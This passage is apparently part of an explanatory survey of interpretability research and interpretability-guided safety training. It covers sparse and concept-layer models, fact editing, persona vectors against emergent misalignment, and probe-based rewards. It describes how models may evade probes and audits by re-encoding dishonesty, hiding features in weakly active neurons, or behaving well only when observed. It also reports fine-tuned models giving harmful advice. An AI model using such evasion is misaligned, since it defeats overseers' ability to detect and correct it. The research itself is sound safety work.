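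In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compared networks that use softmax linear units (SoLU) with ordinary ones in randomised, blinded tests. When people looked at the neurons briefly, significantly more of those in the SoLU networks seemed to respond to something a person could name. The SoLU networks also performed about as well as the ordinary ones. Cammarata has since argued that many ordinary neurons make sense to someone who studies them for longer, so some of the improvement may have been in how quickly people could understand the neurons.

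The researchers also found a loophole created by layer normalisation, a step in transformers that subtracts the average from a list of activations and rescales the result to a standard size. After this step, the two outputs in the table have the same length again. A network can therefore keep using features that it spreads thinly across many neurons, as long as no single neuron is very active. Barez and colleagues call this smuggling, in which the suppressed neurons still respond to many unrelated things and later normalisation can make them strong enough to matter.

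An auditor who read only the strongly active neurons would miss whatever the network encodes in the weakly active ones. If the toy models of superposition are a guide, networks represent the most important features in their own dimensions and rare ones in shared dimensions. A behaviour that a model shows only once in a million conversations would then be unlikely to have its own neuron.

### Holding almost every weight at zero

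Barez and colleagues see the smuggling as a reason to constrain the whole network at once. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on dictionaries for GPT-4, did this with a team there by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called channels, which its neurons and attention heads read from and add to. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron reads from all the channels. In the sparsest of the new models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can use only a few channels. If such a network spread a concept over 50 channels, every neuron that used the concept would need 50 nonzero weights to read it, and the network has too few for that.

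Training starts with a dense network. After each ordinary update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each layer's tables and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over roughly the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can come back if its next update makes it large enough to displace another.

The researchers allowed one dense table as an exception. It records which token tends to follow which, so its meaning is obvious, and without it the sparse weights would have to store those pairs. They also limited activations so that about one in four is nonzero.

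They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they measured how small a part of the network could do the job:

1. They divided the network into nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel.
2. An optimisation procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes that still did the task well. It froze every other node at its average activation over the training data.
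3. The procedure had to reach an error of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
4. The researchers counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, and averaged the counts over the tasks.

The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The counting method exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the procedure removes nodes but not the weights between the remaining nodes. A dense circuit therefore keeps every weight that connects its nodes, including any that contribute nothing. Still, the model needed the small circuits to do the task, since performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running.

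### Nine weights that close a quotation

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model produces the matching closing mark using 12 nodes and nine edges.

A neuron in the first layer detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and copies the type from there. Suppose the model has read "print", then an opening bracket with a single quotation mark, then "hello". With invented values, the head works like this:

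| | print | bracket and single mark | hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

The head outputs about −1, which makes a closing single quotation mark more likely. If the text had opened with a double quotation mark, the output would be about +1.

The explanation assumes that the signal directing the head to a quotation mark is constant. Gao and colleagues tested this assumption on all kinds of code by replacing the signal with a fixed number. This harmed the model's predictions about 18% as much as removing the signal did, so the assumption holds well but not perfectly. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

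A circuit for closing lists was more useful because it let the researchers predict when the model would fail. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets, and a flat list needs one. To distinguish them, one attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens scores 0.1, and a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens scores 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens scores 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as flat. It does make this error on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to misclassify a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

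This is a clear case of people predicting a model's failure by understanding the model, as Hubinger had hoped they could. But the circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. The researchers thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, which someone auditing a model for a behaviour nobody has noticed would not have.

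Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained each by hand in about a day's work. The circuits for harder tasks still included nodes that served several purposes. The researchers also acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description fits.

### What the zeros cost

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both in training and in use. Much of the extra computation is due to the hardware. Modern AI chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second with these blocks and about 60 trillion without them. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered at random and don't form such blocks, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower parts.

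Better software could make sparse networks more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for them would be less efficient than chips for dense networks, because they would need extra space for wiring. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

At a given size, a sparser model has smaller circuits and makes worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

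They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with mappings called bridges that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and a bridge is another learned mapping, so it carries the risks that Sutter and colleagues described.

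### One weight at a time

Small circuits don't show that the whole network is readable, because the researchers chose the tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from the neuron layers of four models without choosing tasks, and asked whether one short rule could describe when each weight matters.

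The researchers first set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. Given those places, a language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short programs, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

Suppose the model's average error is 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the error to 2.009, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it scores 80%. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

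| Model | Same text as the rule came from | New text | Reliably, over ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Its dense counterpart | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The second sparse model, built by Drori, keeps a dense output layer and gives up less capability than a fully sparse one.

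These results support the claim that sparsity makes weights more readable, since the sparse models' pass rates on the strictest test are at least six times those of the dense models. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still fail it. Among weights with large effects, about a quarter pass in the sparse models. Counting the zeros as readable because they do nothing would raise the total to over 99% in a model where 99% of the weights are zero, but it wouldn't explain any more of what the model does.

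Passing the test also shows only that people know when a weight matters, not what it does. The language model that wrote the rules was given just eight tokens on either side of each affected place, so the test favours weights that respond to nearby text, such as words like "shouted" around speech. A weight that mattered only when a model was misleading someone would be hard to describe in terms of nearby text.

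### Named concepts before the output

Guide Labs, an AI company, instead leaves most of the network as it is. Its model, Steerling-8B, has a layer just before the output that expresses each prediction in terms of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and argue that methods such as saliency maps are unreliable because they try to explain networks that weren't trained to be explainable. Julius Adebayo, a researcher at Guide Labs, used sanity checks in 2018 to show that some saliency maps hardly depend on what a network has learned.

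The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020. These models first estimate how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present, then predict the answer from those estimates alone. No list covers everything needed to predict text, so later versions added a channel for information the list misses.

In Steerling-8B, a transformer with about eight billion weights produces a list of activations h for each token. The concept layer rewrites it as

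h = k + u + r

where k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and r is whatever remains. The model's score for a possible output token y is the product of h with a list of weights for that token, W_y. Products of this kind can be split up, so

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

and the first term splits further into one contribution per concept. For the token "goal", with invented numbers, this might give:

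| Part | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Contract law (named) | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Remainder | | | 0.3 |
| Total score | | | 2.4 |

Setting football to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 1.8. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee such an exact effect, because it only approximates the activations and the original network doesn't use the autoencoder's dictionary.

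Exactness is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because the remainder is defined as whatever makes the sum correct. If a random direction that contributes 0.2 replaced the football direction, the remainder would become 1.9 and the total would still be 2.4. Madsen and colleagues note that a split can be exact but uninformative. Whether the concepts mean anything depends on the training.

To get concepts for that training, the team had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, then grouped them into over 33,000 concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label the training text. In training, Steerling-8B then has four goals besides predicting text:

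- The named concepts should match the labels.
- The unnamed concepts should capture what the named ones miss.
- The two sets should carry different information.
- The model should not depend on the remainder, which the procedure randomly blanks to discourage this.

The labels apply to whole passages, so training combines a concept's strengths at different tokens, treating each strength as an independent probability. If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. One strong token is enough to satisfy the label, even if the model puts the concept at the wrong word. The labels are also fairly loose. In evaluations, judges rated each label's relevance from 1 to 5, and a 2 counted as a success. A separate study tested whether the concepts' names made sense to people.

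Researchers can also find which input words mattered to Steerling-8B's output with a more careful kind of ablation, in which they hide a word and measure how the output changes. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens, so text with a hidden word is a familiar kind of input.

### A concept for deception

The library covers the content and tone of a text, the groups of people it concerns, and a category called alignment. Some of its concepts may therefore sound relevant to safety, but the labels only describe what is in a passage. The label "deception" would fit an essay about fraud, but a model's false report that "all tests passed" would be labeled as text about software. The concept layer couldn't learn from those labels that the report is a lie.

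A named concept can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that has picked up information about gender. The contribution of "sports" to an output would be numerically correct, but the label would hide part of the reason for it. Information can also pass through the unnamed concepts, which greatly outnumber the named ones. The paper reports that larger models rely more on concepts and less on the remainder for their predictions, but this should reassure an auditor only to the extent that the increase comes from named concepts.

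The transformer before the concept layer is as opaque as any other. The concept layer can show that football contributed to "goal", but not how the network computed that football was relevant. A plan to deceive someone could develop over many earlier layers and appear in the concept layer only as an ordinary choice of words. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

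### Does attention design matter?

Some design choices may affect readability by accident. In standard attention, each head has its own keys, which determine where it looks, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a set of keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. He removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task:

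| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeating a sequence (induction) | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Recalling facts all models in the family know | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. He notes that most leading models already use grouped-query attention or something similar, so they may be easier to study than people assume. The circuits in Qwen2.5 stayed in the same place when he changed the set of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only four on the larger set of facts that this model could recall.

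The two families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. The counts may not be comparable either, because removing a shared set of values disables every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set, so six removals could affect 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

A single point of failure also needn't be a readable circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in the first layer, both for names and for facts. It may do something basic that many tasks need, like the transistors whose removal stopped *Donkey Kong*. Venkatesh did not test circuits for deception or pursuing goals, and says whether they are concentrated too is an open question.

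Researchers can also make attention more readable. Barez and colleagues describe a method that further trains an already trained language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens. Performance stays close to the original, and attribution graphs become simpler because fewer components connect one feature to another. The method doesn't make the neurons any clearer, but it takes less compute than training a sparse model from scratch.

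### Does readability have to cost capability?

Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes with and without the concept layer, across a 1,000-fold range of computation. Contrary to the common view, they report that the layer imposes only a small penalty, which stays fixed as models grow. They also report that larger models had clearer concepts. In Steerling-8B, the layer accounts for 4% of the parameters, and the team expects this to fall below 1% in models of frontier size. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

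These are the developer's own figures. The comparison with other open models can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because those models also had different data, architectures and amounts of training. Steerling-8B might have scored lower because of the concept layer, its shorter training, or both. The comparison of models with and without the layer is much better evidence. But the conclusion about frontier models is an extrapolation, and the trends from small models predicted Steerling-8B's own error only to within 0.11 nats. That is about twice the gap between Hyena and the transformer that Arora and colleagues investigated, so the layer could modestly increase error at larger scale without anyone noticing.

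SoLU's developers also reported little or no loss of performance, but later found that much of the mixing remained in the weakly active neurons. Barez and colleagues write that weight sparsity trades capability against readability, makes training unstable and requires much more computation. Their discussion of readable designs doesn't cover concept layers, so it neither confirms nor refutes Guide Labs' claim.

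The two results are compatible because the methods make different things readable. A concept layer constrains only the last step of the computation and leaves the transformer's earlier steps unconstrained. Weight sparsity constrains nearly every step, which is why it makes models so much less efficient but can reveal how they reach an answer. The evidence so far suggests that developers can get labelled outputs with little loss of efficiency, but can't get a readable mechanism without a large loss. The gap in understanding that Barez and colleagues describe mostly concerns the mechanism.

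As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest seeking readability only where it matters most. Developers would train a sparse model, connected by bridges to a frontier model, on a narrow set of tasks such as deception, refusal or pursuing goals. This might support an argument that the frontier model is safe to use, though it would not explain the whole model. Gao and colleagues leave this to future work, and developers would need to know in advance which situations would bring out the dangerous behaviour.

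## Can knowledge of a model's internals be used to train safer models?

Developers can use what they know about a trained model to correct something it has learned by editing its weights, or to influence what it learns next by using its activations during further training. Neither method changes the model's architecture. Researchers have tested both, and one early test gave a discouraging result.

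### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. For example, it could make a model answer that the Space Needle is somewhere other than Seattle. Meng and colleagues chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where a model carries information about a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it.

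Causal tracing works like this:

1. Researchers give the model the start of a sentence, "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record the probability of "Seattle". In one example it was 0.923.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They run the noised sentence again, but restore the original activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

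If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, that would recover (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of what the noise removed.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and 28 layers. They then tried to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ is its probability afterwards, the edit's score is

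(p′ − p)/(1 − p)

so an edit that makes the model certain of the false answer scores 1.

Contrary to expectation, the edits didn't work best where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, stronger tracing results were associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

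These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME nearly always works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had few failures to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from that last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task that imitated the tracing procedure by requiring the edit to make the model answer correctly despite the noise.

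They suggest this happens because a transformer builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. If so, many layers could store a given fact, and tracing finds the ones that happen to store it.

The tracing did help to show which token's activations matter most for recalling a fact, and edits aimed at that token work better on average. But finding where a model carries information turned out to be a different problem from finding where to intervene. Researchers often check interpretability claims by editing the place where they think a network stores something and taking a change in behaviour as confirmation. This result weakens that check, because the same edit might have worked just as well somewhere else.

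The study covered two models and short English prompts about simple facts, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models could differ. They also think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still list knowledge editing among the ways mechanistic understanding can support safety.

### Supplying a bad trait so that the model doesn't learn it

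Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can change more than developers intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm to someone who asked about everyday life. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025, are one way to prevent it. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. The vector v is the difference between its average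 activations in the two cases:

v = average(evil) − average(helpful)

Developers compute this vector for each layer and choose the layer where adding it changes the model's behaviour most. Because they choose the layer by testing the intervention itself, they avoid the mistake that Hase and colleagues found.

During fine-tuning, developers add the vector to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + αv

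where α sets the strength. It may seem backwards to push a model towards evil in order to prevent it. But suppose the training data would be easiest to predict if the model's activations had a strength of 3 along the evil direction. Without the vector, training adjusts the weights until they produce that 3 themselves. If the added vector supplies 3, the weights have nothing left to learn in this direction, and if it supplies 5, they learn −2 to compensate. Developers stop adding the vector when training ends, so only the part in the weights remains.

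Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this independently. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They compared persona vectors with several defences that don't require anyone to find a trait inside the model:

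- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant" and leaves this instruction out afterwards. The bad behaviour then fits the instruction, so the model has less reason to adopt it generally.
- Extra examples dilute the harmful data with ordinary, harmless answers, here 5% more data. The researchers picked these at random or selected those that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned one does.
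- A penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions.

The table shows averages over the four datasets:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Selected extra examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Random extra examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
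| Penalty for changed predictions | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

Persona vectors were the most effective at preventing emergent misalignment, but the selected examples came very close. Kaczér and colleagues treat a drop in the last column as a drawback, because they wanted defences that a company could apply to its customers' fine-tuning without stopping the model from learning what is in the data. The selected examples did better than persona vectors by that standard.

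Whether persona vectors impaired learning depended on the kind of training. When the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, accuracy was higher with them than with ordinary fine-tuning (48.8% against 41.6%). But they did impair reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. Without a defence, a smaller Qwen2.5 model improved from 66% to 91% on school arithmetic. With a weak persona vector it stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%, while with inoculation prompting it also reached 91%. Persona vectors probably impaired learning here because a model steered towards evil produces fewer good attempts to learn from.

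Most of these scores come from single training runs. Kaczér and colleagues concluded that carefully selected examples were the best defence overall. In their tests, adding the persona vector prevented nearly all the emergent misalignment. This supports the idea behind persona vectors but doesn't show that developers need them to get this benefit.

The table also understates how well inoculation prompting can work, since it worked much better on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers already use it for frontier models. For GPT-4.1, the paper found that mixing the model's reports about itself into the training data worked better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to teach models a similar lesson in an earlier stage of training. One version cut misaligned answers from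 49% to 21% on questions about the kind of risky advice the models were later trained to give. Plain inoculation prompting did better than every version on those questions and about equally well on others.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, removes an unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. Developers subtract the concept's direction from the activations, much as in amnesic probing, so the model has to learn its task without the concept. Researchers have mostly tested this method and persona vectors on small datasets designed to teach a model something undesirable. Models learn many things at once from ordinary training data, which has no labels for the undesirable ones.

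### Choosing what to learn from real data

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, wants to make this kind of control a normal part of training, and calls its programme intentional design. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that such a text would strengthen, and wants developers to be able to teach the model the mathematics without the pirate voice. Goodfire acknowledges that there are other ways to solve this toy problem, such as rewriting the data.

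Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried this on realistic data. They used Dolci, an open dataset for preference training, which gives a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to write answers like the preferred one. In theory, the best the training can do is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for an answer and β controls how far the model may move from its old behaviour. If people tend to prefer answers with bold text, perhaps because those answers are also better, the reward will favour bold text for its own sake.

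Reward shaping corrects for this by subtracting a measurement s of the unwanted property, taken from the model's activations:

r′ = r − λs

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the one with bold text gets a reward of 1.5 and the plain one gets 1. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the bold answer over the plain one by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. If s is 0.5 for the bold answer and 0 for the plain one, setting λ to 1 makes the rewards equal, so training doesn't change the odds. A larger λ would make bold text rarer than it was before training.

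Before training Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find which features distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This predicted 90% of the variation in how broad features of the model's answers changed after training, and 58% for changes that depended on the kind of question. The same autoencoder measured both the predictions and the results, so these figures don't show that its features describe the behaviour well. But standard safety tests, which don't rely on the autoencoder, supported one prediction. The autoencoder had indicated that the Dolci training data rewards compliance with harmful requests, and the trained model did worse on tests of resistance to them.

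That is useful to know before paying for a training run. Changing what the model learned was harder. Most methods for suppressing a single kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, suppressed other formatting too. Methods based on autoencoder features were more precise but weaker, probably because each feature covered only some uses of bold text.

They had more success at restoring the model's refusals of harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently improved these refusals without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Inoculation prompting, the simple alternative that had done well elsewhere, gave no consistent improvement, so here a method that used internals worked better. Developers could also increase λ to get more refusals than the data would teach, though this somewhat reduced general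 accuracy.

Finally, Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four narrow behaviours that the autoencoder had found:

- flattering people who proposed speculative physics
- writing questionable fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- inventing links to resources on sensitive subjects

The best method reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The researchers think the other three were too closely connected with things the model learned elsewhere. For example, filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference data didn't stop the model from learning to write more of it, and an earlier stage of training contained many more examples.

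### Rewarding a model by its own activations

The best-known result of Goodfire's programme concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, but a model's activations often contain some information about whether a claim is true. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this information to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, with reinforcement learning.

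Their method uses probes on the activations:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model has to reconsider it. It can keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Other probes estimate how likely it is that the withdrawal or correction deals with the error. Training rewards the model according to this estimate, and also for being clear and staying on topic.

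The researchers trained the probes to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model that could search the web. Using the probes for 300 steps of reinforcement learning cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost about $344,000.

Prasad and colleagues report that the system produces 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This is how the reduction breaks down:

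| Source | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| After a correction appears in its answer, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained model would make about 90 when used alone. It would make 42 if probes also checked every answer and helped choose among 32 versions of each correction written by the model. Most of the improvement therefore comes from monitoring the model in use. With the same monitoring but no reinforcement learning, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

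The probes contained information that was hard to get otherwise. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate its own corrections in words, the ratings were a much worse guide. With 256 attempts to choose from, the researchers got a successful result almost 15 percentage points more often using the probes than using the ratings.

The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Nine of ten benchmark scores changed by no more than a point, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model also made as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. But the monitoring missed 44% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitoring caught. Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers, so the same mistakes could appear in both, although the researchers checked many of its judgements by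 hand.

### Learning around the measurement

The main objection is that training may change how a model represents something without changing what it does. A probe for dishonesty detects a pattern in the activations that accompanied dishonesty when researchers built the probe. If training penalises the model whenever the probe detects that pattern, the model may become more honest, or it may come to represent dishonesty in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both outcomes avoid the penalty, but the second leaves developers with a dishonest model and a useless probe. Hubinger warned of something similar in 2019.

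Goodfire's essay accepts part of the objection. It agrees that if the data requires a model to learn some concept, blocking updates along one fixed direction will eventually fail because the model will learn to express the concept another way, and that simply training a model against a probe ruins the probe. It replies that developers shouldn't oppose what the model is learning from the data, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop", after the algorithm that works out how to adjust each weight.

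If developers penalize the evil direction, training still favors learning the trait, because the trait makes the data easier to predict. The model can do best by learning it in a form that escapes the penalty. If developers instead add the evil direction during training, the data is already easy to predict, and the model gains little by learning the trait in any form. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to hide the trait from a detector.

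Results from Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters in practice and is easy to get wrong. They first tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model on the preferred answers, although training on the data was making it refuse less. Afterwards, the refusal direction had less effect on the model, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly solved the problem. They then added the refusal direction on the rejected answers instead, where it could account for the refusals the model was learning to avoid. This worked better and left the direction more usable.

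As a different precaution, the work on hallucinations applied the reward probes during training to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. Changes to the new model's internal representations therefore couldn't affect its reward unless they changed what it wrote. The model could still learn to write text that fools the probes, such as a confident but wrong correction. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since a check using Gemini confirmed that the trained model's corrections had improved. The probes also worked about equally well on the new model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues note that this could change with more training.

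In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed using interpretability as a test set, an independent check on models after training. A related worry is that this check may no longer be independent if developers also use interpretability during training. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools for training have to use little compute, but developers can use slower and more thorough ones to test a model before release.

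How much this helps depends on whether the tools fail in the same cases. If each of two tools misses 10% of problems, both will miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but the full 10% if they miss the same problems. Goodfire recognises this danger. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent features, so they may miss the same problems. Goodfire describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

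### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Developers don't have to know how a model represents a particular fault to fix it. They can try many changes to the training and keep those that work. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes AI agents doing this. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents looked for ways to train a model that would reduce it without making the model less capable.

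Anthropic measured each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. For example, raising a model's score on an honesty test from 40% to 91% would close 85% of the gap. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours.

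The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 then trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored close to the released version on the same ten failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cautions that these results don't extend to alignment in general.

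The study tested whether agents can do alignment research, not whether knowledge of a model's internals helps them do it. An agent might have used a probe or a persona vector, but the headline results don't separate methods that used internals from methods that didn't. Scores for behaviour guided the agents, and a good method would score well even if nobody knew what it changed inside the model. The study therefore sets a demanding standard for intentional design. Trial and error now looks like a strong competitor in safety training as well as in architecture design, at least for faults that developers can already measure.

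Knowledge of internals may be more useful where there is no good score. Applying an autoencoder to Dolci revealed problems that nobody had set out to test for, and developers could then write benchmarks for those problems and have automated researchers work on them. An automated search would also be a good way to test Goodfire's claims. Two groups of agents could work on the same failures with the same resources, with only one group given access to the model's activations.

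### From partial knowledge to a claim of safety

Suppose a method reduces a dangerous behaviour, and an inspection of the model's internals finds nothing wrong. How much safer we should think the model is depends on what the inspection would have missed. For example, suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and an audit that can explain 90% of the model finds none.

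If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, the audit had a 90% chance of finding it, and the probability that the model contains one falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or 1.1%. But dangerous mechanisms may be concentrated in the part that nobody can explain, because they are rarely active or because training with similar tools has already removed the obvious ones. If the audit had only a 20% chance of finding the mechanism, the probability falls only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or 8.2%. Someone who treats the 90% as a detection rate will be far too confident, and nobody knows the true rate for a large model.

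Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly". They also explain why developers might still want to study a model's internals. Safety training based on human ratings, and tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, can fail if a model behaves well only because it is being observed.

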